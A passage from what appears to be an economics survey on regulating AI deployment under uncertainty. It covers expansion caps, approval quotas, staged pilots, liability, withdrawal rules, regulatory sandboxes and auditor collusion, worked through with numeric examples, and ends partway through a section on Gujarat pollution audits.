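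Below the limit, the best policy is to neither subsidise nor tax expansion. In the example, a developer that learns before release that its system is harmful will hold it back, because it would lose 2 by entering one region. A subsidy of 3 for entering would make it release the system anyway. A tax of 7 would cause the opposite mistake. A developer with no bad news expects to gain only 6.4 from entering, so it would stay out even though society wants it to enter. Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that some subsidies give the same worst-case guarantee as the plain limit. They also showed that the plain limit does at least as well in every case and better in some, as long as the alternative doesn't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalising expansion.

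Unlike a tax on each step, a fixed entry fee doesn't affect how far the developer goes once it has paid. Koh and Sanguanmoo include such a fee only when the regulator also values the revenue. In the example, the regulator could charge up to 6.4 for permission to enter the first region without driving the developer away, because the possibility of learning more could only make entry more attractive.

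The regulator should move the limit only when its own beliefs change. If its monitoring brought its estimate of the risk below 0.11, it would open the second region. It should not open the region just because the developer says it has become more confident, since a weakly optimistic developer would say the same. Test results that the regulator can check do change its beliefs, so a developer with strong evidence can still get the limit raised.

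This rule is also unusually easy for the regulator to keep. If a developer stops early, the regulator infers that the technology has already gone at least as far as the regulator would want, and so has no reason to encourage further expansion. If the developer reaches the limit, the developer might be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator has a reason to keep the limit in place. Koh and Sanguanmoo found that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other rule with the same guarantee has this property. For example, a regulator that had promised a subsidy would be tempted to cancel it partway through.

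Their argument gives little guidance on where to set the limit, and a regulator that badly misjudges the risk will set it badly. The argument also depends on the firm preferring to stop if it knew the technology was harmful. The developer in the running example gains 5 even from a harmful release, so it would always expand to the limit. The limit would still protect society, but society would get no benefit from the developer's knowledge.

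In a follow-up, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), firms also learn by waiting, as when a side effect takes time to appear. A cap on how much the firm can expand in each period then gives the best guarantee. A firm that expands slowly can still stop at a smaller scale if bad news arrives later.

### Fixing the share of approvals

A regulator may also have to rely on tests designed by someone whose bias it doesn't know. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, assume that the adviser cares about the decision-maker's payoff but also prefers some actions to others, whatever the facts. The decision-maker knows neither this preference nor which tests the adviser can run. They find that the best rule is always a quota, which fixes in advance how often the decision-maker will take each action. The evidence then determines only when to take each one.

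The main illustration is a chief executive who tells every division to dismiss 10% of its staff. A manager who wants a large or small division can't change its size by designing a slanted evaluation. The manager can influence only who is dismissed, and on that question has the same interests as the firm.

The developer in the running example fits this description. Its payoff from release equals 5% of society's payoff plus a flat 9.5. Suppose it has many systems, of which 30% are harmful, and designs the test for them itself. If the regulator approves whatever looks safe enough, society's payoff is zero, as in the previous section. If the regulator instead commits to approving the best-looking 70%, the developer collects the same flat amount whichever test it chooses. It cares only about its small share of the harm, so it chooses the most accurate test it has. With a perfect test, society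 gets the full-information payoff of 7 per system.

However, the developer may not have a good test. With the independent test from the previous section, which makes 10% errors in each direction, only 66 of every 100 systems pass. A 70% quota then forces the regulator to approve four of the systems that failed, and society's payoff per system drops from 3.6 to 0.8. With no useful test, the regulator fills the quota at random, and society loses 14 per system.

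The regulator can choose the quota that minimises its greatest possible regret. Regret is the gap between what the regulator gets and what it could have got if it had known the developer's bias and the available tests. If it approves a share s of systems, its regret is 20s when no test is informative and 7 − 10s when a perfect test exists. The two are equal when s is about 23%, which gives a regret of about 4.7. A regulator that simply responds to the evidence could have a regret as high as 7.

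This recommendation depends heavily on the regulator's goal. A regulator that wanted the highest guaranteed payoff, instead of the lowest regret, would set the quota at zero, which is a ban, because it can't rule out that the tests are useless. The recommendation is more attractive when the regulator knows roughly how good the available tests are and what share of systems should pass.

### Making approval less likely when the firm gains more

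A developer often has several versions of a product and shows the regulator only the one it likes best. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, studied an agent that can hide projects but can't misrepresent the ones it proposes. They give the example of merger control, where a firm proposes one merger and the authority doesn't see the others it could have proposed.

Suppose a developer could release a restricted version of a system, worth 8 to society and 4 to the developer, or an unrestricted version, worth 3 to society and 10 to the developer. If the regulator approves anything that benefits society, the developer proposes the unrestricted version, and society gets 3 instead of 8. If the regulator approves the unrestricted version only 40% of the time, proposing it is worth 4 to the developer on average, no more than the restricted version, so the developer has no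 reason to hide the restricted version. If the unrestricted version were worth 16 to the developer, the regulator would have to cut the approval probability to 25%.

Guo and Shmaya found the rule with the smallest worst-case regret when the agent can propose only one project. Under this rule, the principal always approves projects that are good enough for it, and approves the others with a probability that falls as the agent's own gain rises. If the principal could not randomise, the rule would reduce to a list of permitted projects, as in Holmström's problem.

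The regulator can do better by letting the developer submit several proposals at once. Suppose the regulator doesn't know what other versions exist and would approve the unrestricted version half the time. The developer would propose that version, for an expected payoff of 5, and society's expected payoff would be 1.5. If the developer can submit both versions, the regulator can approve the unrestricted one with probability 1/6 and the restricted one otherwise. The developer's expected payoff is still 5, but society's rises to about 7.2. Guo and Shmaya found that allowing two proposals is enough to get the full reduction in worst-case regret.

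These rules require the regulator to reject by lottery some projects that it knows would benefit society, which a public agency might find hard to defend. The regulator would also need to estimate the firm's profit. A stricter test for more profitable products would have a similar effect and be easier to explain. The model assumes that no project is worse for the principal than rejection, so a regulator would first have to screen out harmful projects.

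### When human discretion makes decisions worse

Discretion is also an issue when a person can decide whether to follow an algorithm's prediction. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, showed that requiring a "human in the loop" can lower the quality of decisions. Rules often include this requirement on the assumption that it can only help.

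In Xu's model, the principal sees the algorithm's prediction and either acts on it or hands the decision to an agent. The agent also sees the prediction and has some private information and somewhat different preferences. Delegation helps only if the agent's information could lead to either decision and the principal would agree with the agent in both cases.

Suppose society wants to release a system only if its risk is below 0.1, but a human reviewer releases anything below 0.3. The algorithm estimates a system's risk at 0.2, so without the reviewer, society would reject it and get a payoff of zero.

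| Algorithm's estimate | Reviewer's estimate after private information (equally likely) | What the reviewer does | Society's payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 or 0.35 | Releases at 0.05, rejects at 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 or 0.25 | Releases either way | −10 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 (no private information) | Rejects | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 or 0.45 | Releases at 0.25, rejects at 0.45 | −7.5 |

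In the first row, the reviewer's information is strong enough to move the estimate past both thresholds, so the reviewer's different preferences do no harm. In the second row, the information is too weak to do this, and requiring human discretion makes society worse off than following the algorithm alone. The last two rows show that a better-informed reviewer can do more harm than an uninformed one, because a little good news is enough to change the reviewer's decision but not the decision society would prefer.

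Xu's result therefore holds only if the reviewer's preferences differ from society's and the reviewer's information is too weak to make up for the difference. If the reviewer shared society's preferences exactly, delegation could never hurt. The model also assumes that the principal knows the reviewer's preferences and how good the reviewer's information is. Xu suggests that the model could explain why people and algorithms often perform poorly together in experiments, but the paper doesn't test this against other explanations, such as people misunderstanding the predictions.

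The model supports discretion in some cases but not in others. Xu describes a child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest-scoring cases are automatically investigated, and a social worker decides whether to investigate the rest. This rule makes sense if social workers tend to investigate too little and seldom know anything that would justify ignoring a very high score.

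## Staged release and withdrawal after approval

A regulator can also gather evidence from real use by letting the developer release a system to a small group, observing what happens, and then deciding whether everyone else may have it. Unlike testing before any release, such a pilot can itself do harm.

In the running example, suppose a pilot reaches 5% of users and has a 0.8 probability of revealing whether the system is harmful. Society's expected payoff from full release is −20, so its expected payoff from the pilot alone is a twentieth of that, or −1. If the pilot shows that the system is harmless, the developer releases it to the remaining 95% of users, which adds 9.5. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the expected gain is about 5.3. If the pilot reveals harm or is inconclusive, the developer withdraws the system. Society's expected payoff from the staged release is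 about 4.3, compared with −20 for full release and zero for a ban.

A larger pilot is more likely to reveal the truth but exposes more people. In the table, the assumed chance of learning the truth grows with the fourth root of the pilot's size and reaches 100% when the pilot includes about 12% of users.

| Share of users in the pilot | Chance of learning the truth | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|
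| 1% | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 4.3 |
| 12% | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| Full release without a pilot | – | −20 |

The best pilot is small because the first few users provide most of the information. If the chance of learning the truth grew in proportion to the number of users, reaching certainty only at full release, no pilot would be worth running here.

### How developer and society choose a pilot

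Guerreiro and colleagues modelled this choice with two periods. In the first, the developer sells licences to some or all of N households. Their use of the system produces public information about its harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of users, κ is the number at which this information is certain to appear, and α is less than 1. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it, and withdrawal prevents any further harm.

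Suppose a licence is worth v to its user, net of any harm the user expects to suffer, and each licence harms each of N households by h. The developer either suffers this harm as a household would (χ = 1) or doesn't (χ = 0). It releases the system to everyone in the first period if χ times its estimate of h is at most v. Society wants this only if (N + χ) times its own estimate of h is at most v. With a million households and χ = 1, the developer would accept about a million times as much harm per household as society would, even if they agreed about the risk. Before regulation, most of the gap between what the two would accept therefore comes from harm to others. The developer's optimism about the risk becomes important once the regulator makes it pay for that harm.

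When the risk is too high for immediate release, society's best choice is a pilot. The pilot should grow until the information from one more user is worth no more than the expected net loss from that user. A developer left to itself wants a larger pilot, or full release without one, because it ignores most of the loss and thinks a good result is more likely than society does. If users also overlook the harm a system does to them, they will pay more for it, which gives the developer even less reason to limit its release.

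### Why taxes on harm fall short

A tax on realised harm works like liability. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it produces the first-best outcome if the developer and society hold the same beliefs but, like liability, fails if the developer is optimistic.

Suppose the developer pays for all the harm but puts the risk at 0.08, while society puts it at 0.3. The developer expects to gain 2 by releasing the system to everyone in the first period, and it would learn at least as much from a full release as from a pilot. It therefore skips the pilot, and society expects to lose 20 in that period.

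A regulator that requires a pilot must also control the decision that follows it. If the 5% pilot reveals nothing, which happens a fifth of the time, the developer still puts the risk at 0.08 and releases the system to everyone else. Society's payoff is then about 0.5 instead of 4.3.

The regulator could instead tax expected harm before release, using its own estimate of the risk. At a risk of 0.3, the tax on full release would be 28.5, and no developer would pay it. The tax on the pilot is harder to set. A developer that puts the risk at 0.1 expects the 5% pilot to lead to full release 72% of the time, while society expects 56%. The developer therefore values the pilot's information at 6.8, and society values it at 5.3. To stop the developer from running too large a pilot, the regulator would have to charge it about 1.5 more than it would charge a developer that shared society's view.

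But the regulator can't see what a developer believes. If it asks, an optimistic developer will claim to be as worried as society is and save the 1.5.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can still produce the right decision in the second period, when the regulator can charge nothing for a system that society wants and take all the revenue from one that it doesn't. The tax can still get the size of the pilot wrong, but the harm may be small. In the example, a pilot on 12% of users instead of 5% leaves society worse off by only about 0.6. They also show that a tax could reach the first best if it confiscated the revenue of any developer whose pilot was the wrong size, though such a tax is close to a direct limit. Their result is therefore a case against simple taxes on each licence sold.

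Under a direct limit, the regulator caps the pilot at the size society wants. Every developer in the model wants at least that many users, so they all run pilots of exactly that size, whatever they believe. After seeing the results, the regulator either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This policy reaches the first best in the model without the regulator having to ask developers about their beliefs. The regulator also doesn't have to commit in advance, because each decision is the one it would want to make at the time. If some developers were more worried than society, they might run pilots that were too small, and the regulator would also need to set a minimum.

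### Prices against quantities

According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Weitzman showed in 1974 that a regulator unsure of firms' costs should limit quantities directly, rather than tax them, when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. In that case, a small mistake in the tax would cause a large swing in quantity.

The same logic applies to the scale of a release. Suppose a developer's profit from one more region falls by 1 with each region it enters, while the harm from one more region rises by 3. The regulator doesn't know whether this developer's profit per region is 2 above or 2 below average. Society would want the more profitable developer to enter half a region more than the average developer. It enters two more under a tax and no more under a cap, so the tax is off by 1.5 regions and the cap by 0.5. Because the loss to society grows with the square of the error, it is nine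 times as large under the tax.

If profit fell by 3 with each region and harm rose by only 1, the tax would be off by about 0.17 regions and the cap by 0.5, so the tax would be better. A tax suits products whose harm grows more evenly with scale, but a cap is better if harm climbs steeply.

This comparison changes when developers are optimistic, because society doesn't want the scale of a release to depend on their optimism at all. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, firms have real information about their costs, and society wants them to act on it to some extent. A cap prevents an optimistic developer from expanding further, whereas a tax lets it do so, whichever curve is steeper. But like any hard limit, a cap also stops the developer from acting on good evidence that only it has. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore think liability works well when developers know much more than regulators,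 disagreement is small, and courts can enforce payment for the harm.

### When a pilot is the wrong test

The first best in this model is the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. Suppose the regulator puts the risk at 30% but the true risk is zero. Immediate release would be worth 10, but the pilot is worth only 8.1 because the regulator blocks the system whenever the pilot reveals nothing. Society loses 1.9 from the regulator's mistake. If delay does no harm, the pilot does better than immediate release whenever the true risk is above about 2%, so a regulator can be far too pessimistic and still be right to require it. The loss from the mistake is larger if the system is urgently needed or a rival can take the market during the pilot.

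The model also assumes that everyone sees the results. In the example, the developer would gain by passing off a bad result as a good one, but not by hiding it, because the regulator also blocks the system after an inconclusive pilot. A pilot that ends before the harm appears would also make a harmful system look harmless, even if the developer is honest. If more than about 17% of harmful systems looked harmless in the pilot, society would do better to ban every system than to rely on pilots.

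The most important assumption is that the developer can reverse the release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if it can't, the regulator should simply permit the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

A pilot can also be too dangerous if a few users are enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the 5% pilot could cause the full harm of 100. The expected harm is then 30, the pilot brings benefits of 0.5, and later release adds 5.3. Society's payoff is about −24, which is even worse than full release because society runs the same risk for a smaller benefit. In this example, the pilot is better than a ban only if it can cause less than about a fifth of the full harm.

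A social media algorithm that misleads its users probably does about 5% of its harm when released to 5% of its users. A system that could help someone design a biological weapon may do all of its harm through one person, so who uses it matters more than how many people do. A regulator could restrict the pilot to people it trusts, but they may never try what a malicious user would.

### Whether learning favours delay or adoption

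Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the damage it could do is large and proportional to its productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A policy that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors might give the best results.

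Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if society learns about harms only by using AI, it should generally adopt AI faster to find and respond to the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

The two sides disagree mainly about how learning happens. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, people in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learn about the risk as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. In the running example, waiting would be worth 5.6 if it had a 0.8 probability of revealing the truth, compared with 4.3 for the pilot, but it would be worth zero if it revealed nothing. Ignoring the benefits lost in the meantime, waiting is better than the pilot if its probability of revealing the truth is above about 0.62.

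Whether a harm can be assessed before release probably depends on the type of harm. Researchers can study some of a system's dangerous abilities in a laboratory without releasing it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises Gans's argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

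Even if society can learn only from use, a pilot should start early but stay small when a small one reveals most of what society needs to know. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to identify harms while the damage can still be limited. Small pilots won't reveal every harm on Gans's list. A pilot on 5% of users may show how students use a system for homework, but it would reveal little about what happens to wages when every employer has it.

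### Withdrawal, authorisation and liability

A regulator can keep learning after it has approved a system for everyone. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model a firm that pays for tests before releasing a product, and everyone keeps learning from the product's use after release. Society's best plan keeps the two thresholds from Wald's solution, for giving up and for release, and adds a third between them. The firm should withdraw a released product if the probability that it is good falls to this third threshold.

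The regulator should therefore sometimes leave a system on the market that it wouldn't have approved on the same evidence. Suppose the system is harmful with probability p, and another year of use is worth 10 − 100p to society and reveals whether it is harmful. If it is harmless, the following year is worth another 10. Keeping the system on the market is then worth 20 − 110p, which is positive when p is below about 0.18. Counting only the first year, keeping it would be worthwhile only when p is below 0.1. Before release, the regulator can be stricter because the firm can still learn from tests that don't expose the public.

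Without regulation, the firm in this model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani compared three ways to change this.

| Regime | Who decides on release | Who decides on withdrawal | Effect on testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The firm | The firm, which pays for as long as a harmful product stays on the market | The firm tests less, because liability lowers its expected profit |
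| Withdrawal regulation | The firm | The regulator | The firm tests more than under liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point |
| Authorisation | The regulator | The regulator | The firm tests too much or too little, depending on how much others gain from a good product |

The best level of liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm receives all of it, full liability is enough to reach the first best. If others benefit too, a firm that pays for all the harm gives up on testing too soon and withdraws the product too early, so the best liability is less than the full harm.

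Authorisation works better than liability when a product greatly benefits people other than the firm. If the benefits to others are moderate, the regulator should combine the two, because a firm that gains from approval and doesn't pay for harm will spend too much testing unpromising products. If the benefits are large, the regulator should drop liability. It should also lower its standards for both approval and continued sale, to give the firm more reason to keep testing.

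This bears on a legal dispute over whether a regulator's approval should protect a firm from later lawsuits. The US Supreme Court accepted this protection for medical devices in 2008 and rejected it for drugs in 2009. In the model, the protection makes sense only when a good product brings large benefits to others, as a vaccine does in a pandemic. Several governments protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines from liability.

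Some evidence suggests that liability discourages innovation. An earlier draft of Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. This supports the model's claim that liability can be too strong, but it is unclear from the fall in patents whether society lost good products or bad ones.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani also point out that drugs, which bring large health benefits, face strict trials but rarely lead to liability, while aircraft makers face quicker certification but a serious threat of lawsuits. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight. The comparison fits their model, but it covers only a few industries and describes how governments regulate without showing that they regulate well. The two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX are a reason to doubt that its certification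 was strict enough.

In the running example, the developer receives the whole benefit, so the model of Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani supports full liability. Guerreiro and colleagues would favour a pilot followed by a decision from the regulator. The recommendations differ because Henry and colleagues assume that the firm and the regulator interpret the evidence in the same way, and that the firm can pay damages. The argument for a pilot is stronger if the developer is optimistic or has too few assets to pay them.

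### When to promise not to reopen a case

The power to reverse an approval gives the regulator a reason to approve uncertain products, but it can also deter firms from pursuing good ones. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies this trade-off. In its model, a product's effect becomes known only through use, and a firm that has to withdraw its product bears a cost.

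Suppose a loan product would last for two years. If it is good, it is worth 10 a year to society and earns the firm 1. If it is bad, it costs society 20 a year but earns the firm 6, because it sells best to customers who misunderstand it. The first year reveals which it is. If the chance that it is bad is 0.4, selling it for both years would cost society 4 on average. But if withdrawal costs society 5, the regulator should allow the first year and order withdrawal if the product turns out to be bad, which is worth 2 to society on average. The regulator should block the product from the start only if withdrawal would cost more than 10.

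Now suppose the chance that the product is bad is only 0.2, but withdrawal would cost 15.

| Policy | Firm's expected profit | Does the firm proceed? | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator will withdraw a bad product | −0.2 | No | 0 |
| Regulator promises never to reopen the case | 4 | Yes | 8 |
| Regulator will withdraw a bad product but pays the firm 1 if it does | 0 | Yes (just) | 9 |

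If the regulator can't compensate the firm, promising not to reopen the case can help, but only under certain conditions. Ottaviani and Wickelgren found that society must expect to gain from the product even without later review, the threat of review must be enough to stop the firm from offering it, and the product must benefit people other than the firm. A regulator should not make this promise for the system in the running example, because society expects to lose from its release and the developer would release it despite the threat of review.

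A regulator could also promise to reverse only the worst mistakes. This would encourage firms to proceed while still protecting the public from severe harm. But this promise is less credible than a promise not to reopen cases at all, because a firm can easily tell whether a regulator has reopened a case but can hardly check which standard the regulator applied.

The threat of review can also improve a firm's behaviour. If the firm learns the product's effect before the regulator does, it may behave better to show that the product is good. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited the forwarding of messages on WhatsApp partly to earn goodwill from policymakers. In their model, this signalling works only when the firm earns more from products that are better for society, because otherwise a firm with a harmful product has the strongest reason to imitate a firm with a good one.

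A firm may also make its product harder to withdraw. In the case with a 0.4 chance of a bad product, suppose the firm could raise the cost of withdrawal from 5 to 21 after approval. The regulator would then leave even a bad product on the market, because withdrawing it would cost more than the 20 in harm from another year of sales. The firm's expected profit would rise from 1.6 to 6, and society's payoff would fall from 2 to −4.

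The US Federal Trade Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 and sued the company six years later. By then, Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which made a break-up more expensive. An AI developer could similarly make withdrawal more expensive by encouraging hospitals or banks to rebuild their operations around a system during its trial. A regulator that relies on withdrawal should therefore limit both the number of users in a trial and how dependent they become on the system.

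### Who looks for harm after release

A firm may have to choose between looking for harm and developing its product. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between the two. The more it devotes to investigating harm, the less likely it is to finish the product. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market. It can then fine the firm for established harm or try to ban the product without proof.

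It is efficient for the regulator or the firm, whichever can investigate more cheaply, to do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that this is the regulator in aerospace, where methods for assessing harm are well established, and the firm in digital platforms, where regulators find assessment costly.

They also found that rules which lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after release remove the firm's reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will allow the product when nobody knows how harmful it is. A firm that would earn 10 from the product keeps the full 10 if it stays ignorant, while evidence of harm could only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. But efficient regulation then also requires the largest possible fines, which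 take the whole profit of 10, so the firm earns nothing whether or not it has the evidence.

To make the firm investigate, the rules must lead the regulator to make some inefficient decisions. When the expected harm is large, capping the fine at 6 would leave the firm with 4 if it showed that its product was acceptable. When the expected harm is modest, the rules could let the regulator ban products without proof, so that the firm could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

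This is a weakness of relying on withdrawal and fines, but it is probably smaller for AI than the model implies. In the model, the regulator can do nothing before release and the firm can't easily modify its product. Requiring a pilot would let the regulator act before release, and developers can often change an AI system after finding a fault. A rule that allows no sales without evidence could have the opposite problem. Figueroa and colleagues found that a firm that earns nothing without evidence would spend more on investigating harm than society wants.

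When firms race for a market that only one will win, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because falling behind could lose it the market. But since several firms are investigating, the chance that at least one finds the harm may still be higher than with a monopolist. This is more likely when luck plays a large part in who wins.

### Sandboxes and the Mythos release

Regulators already use staged release in finance. In 2015, the UK Financial Conduct Authority introduced a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on limited groups of customers under controlled conditions. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators, including the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, have since adopted the approach. American and German regulators run similar programmes that limit self-driving vehicles to defined areas and set conditions.

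These numbers show that staged release is practical, but not that it prevents harm. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Cornelli and colleagues (2024) for the spread of sandboxes, but that study is about the funding of financial technology firms in the UK. If firms that enter a sandbox raise more money, this could be because investors trust a tested product or because better firms enter. To find out whether sandboxes protect customers, researchers would need to compare customers' losses from products that went through a sandbox with losses from similar products that didn't.

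Finance is also a favourable setting for a pilot because a faulty product sold to a few hundred customers usually does limited damage, and the firm can often repay them. Good results there would be little evidence of how well a pilot would work for an AI system that could do severe harm through a single user.

A developer may also stage a release without a regulator requiring it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe its purpose as learning about potential risks before wider deployment. They recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release for this reason.

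The developer in the running example would never do this, because it gains 5 even from a harmful release and has no use for the information. Assuming that waiting didn't reduce its gain, it would run a pilot voluntarily only if its own share of the harm were greater than 10, because only then would it want to stop a harmful system. By this reasoning, Anthropic expected to lose more than it gained from a harmful release, perhaps through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to things it cares about besides profit. But a company might also restrict a release for publicity or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, so the case is only weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

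Project Glasswing resembles the first stage of the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. In the second stage, a regulator decides whether to allow wider release. Under a voluntary release, the developer makes that decision and also chooses how many users to include. In the running example, a developer that bore 20 of the harm would run the pilot and withdraw a system that proved harmful. But if the pilot revealed nothing, the developer would expect to gain 4 from full release at a risk of 0.3, so it would go ahead even though society would want it to stop.

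## Delegating review to auditors and other third parties

A regulator deciding whether a pilot should lead to full release may not have the staff to judge the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Regulators of new technologies often lack expertise too, and they work more slowly than the firms they oversee. Many therefore delegate part of the review to an auditor, a testing company or another third party. Delegated review helps only if the reviewer looks carefully and reports what it finds.

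### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A regulator that signs every approval has formal authority, but if it knows too little to disagree with a reviewer and signs whatever the reviewer recommends, the reviewer has real authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent try to learn about several possible projects, and the agent recommends the one it likes best. The principal picks her own favourite if she has learned the facts, but if she has learned nothing she accepts the recommendation, because a blind choice could be much worse. The agent therefore gains real authority when the principal has too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a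 thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. A regulator that first looks at a system when the reviewer's report arrives is in much the same position.

More checking by the regulator doesn't always help. The reviewer benefits from its research only when its recommendation determines the decision, so it does less research if it expects the regulator to overrule it. Suppose the best safeguards for a system are worth 10 to society, and the ones the reviewer prefers are worth 8 on average. If the regulator never investigates, the reviewer identifies its preferred safeguards 90% of the time, and society gets 7.2. If the regulator investigates successfully in half of all cases, the reviewer might make half the effort and succeed only 45% of the time. Society then gets 5 from the cases where the regulator's investigation succeeds and 1.8 from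 the others. The total of 6.8 is lower than 7.2, even without counting the resources the regulator spends on its own work.

The reviewer in this example loses interest because the regulator uses what it learns from checking only to replace the recommendation. If the regulator also used those findings to reward accurate reviewers and penalise careless ones, checking could make reviewers work harder.

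Aghion and Tirole found that a principal may do better by giving up formal authority, because an agent that nobody can overrule has the strongest reason to become informed. But the principal then loses control of the choice, which matters more when the agent's preferences are further from the principal's.

### How a reviewer and a firm can collude

A reviewer may know the truth and still not report it. Tirole (1985) studied this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* by adding a supervisor to the principal-agent model. The agent does the work, the supervisor sees something about the work that the principal can't, and the principal relies on the supervisor's report.

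The supervisor and the agent may be able to make hidden transfers to each other, which can give the supervisor a reason to lie. If the principal could observe every payment between them, she could remove that reason by paying the supervisor a fixed wage that didn't depend on his report. Tirole's example is a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and can always report fewer faulty pieces than he found. If the principal punishes the worker for faults, the worker and the engineer can both gain by hiding them and sharing the benefit. If she can observe only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's report is worthless, and she might as well not hire him.

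Tirole thought most hidden transfers take forms other than money. An auditor might hope for next year's contract, or an official for a job in the industry. He cited the sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. Long relationships make such deals easier to keep. Tirole suggested this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and why some civil services rotate their officials.

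### What it takes to prevent a side deal

The independent test described earlier catches 90% of harmful systems and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. If 30 of 100 systems are harmful, 34 fail the test, and 27 of those are harmful. A developer that knows only that its system failed therefore estimates the probability that it is harmful at 27/34, or about 0.79. Release is still worth 10 − 5 × 0.79, or about 6, to the developer, so it would pay the reviewer up to 6 to report a pass. Society would lose about 69 on average from each failed system released this way.

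Suppose the regulator discovers a false report with probability q, and the reviewer then loses L. The reviewer will refuse any payment the developer is willing to make if

qL > 6.

If q is 0.2, the reviewer must have more than about 30 at stake. That stake can include a fine, income from future reviews and the value of its reputation.

Some false passes would do limited damage, but the benefit of the review disappears quickly as they become more common.

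| Share of fails that the reviewer reports as passes | Risk of a system that passes | Society's payoff per system if the regulator approves every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 0.10 (just under) | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.12 | −1.1 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −20 |

Above about 15%, approving systems that pass is worse for society than approving none. A regulator that realised this would stop accepting passes, and developers with harmless systems could no longer get approval. Developers as a group therefore have a reason to want honest reviewers, even though each would like an exception when its own system fails.

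A penalty on the developer also helps, because it reduces what the developer will pay. If the developer loses F when the regulator discovers the deal, the condition becomes q(L + F) > 6. If q is 0.2 and F is 20, the reviewer needs only about 10 at stake. This makes it possible to use small reviewers, if the developer can pay the penalty.

The regulator could instead outbid the developer by paying the reviewer slightly more than 6 for every system it fails. This would work even if the regulator never discovered a false report, and it would cost about 2 per system tested. But the reviewer would then want to fail harmless systems too, or could threaten to. The regulator can avoid this by paying only for failures backed by evidence that can't be forged. The type of evidence also matters in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000), where collusion adds nothing to the principal's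 costs if the supervisor's report is hard information.

A developer might also pay the reviewer to skip the test. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds such deals to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore them if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. In the running example, a developer faces a 34% chance of failing, so a guaranteed pass is worth about 2 more to it than an honest test. If the reviewer also saves 1 by skipping the test, together they gain 3. With q at 0.2, about 15 at stake would deter this deal. But the regulator may find the deal harder to discover, because the reviewer's records contain no bad result.

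The stake the reviewer needs depends on the developer's profit, which may be far larger than the reviewer's fee. If release brought the developer 100 instead of 10, a false pass would be worth about 96, and the reviewer would need about 480 at stake if the detection probability were 0.2. Few auditors could afford to lose almost five times what a large AI developer earns from a release. Raising the detection probability to 0.8 would cut the required stake to about 120, so checking the reviewer's work becomes more important as the product becomes more valuable.

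### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested several of these remedies together. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an annual audit. Under the usual rules, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. An auditor that files a false report can lose its certificate, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

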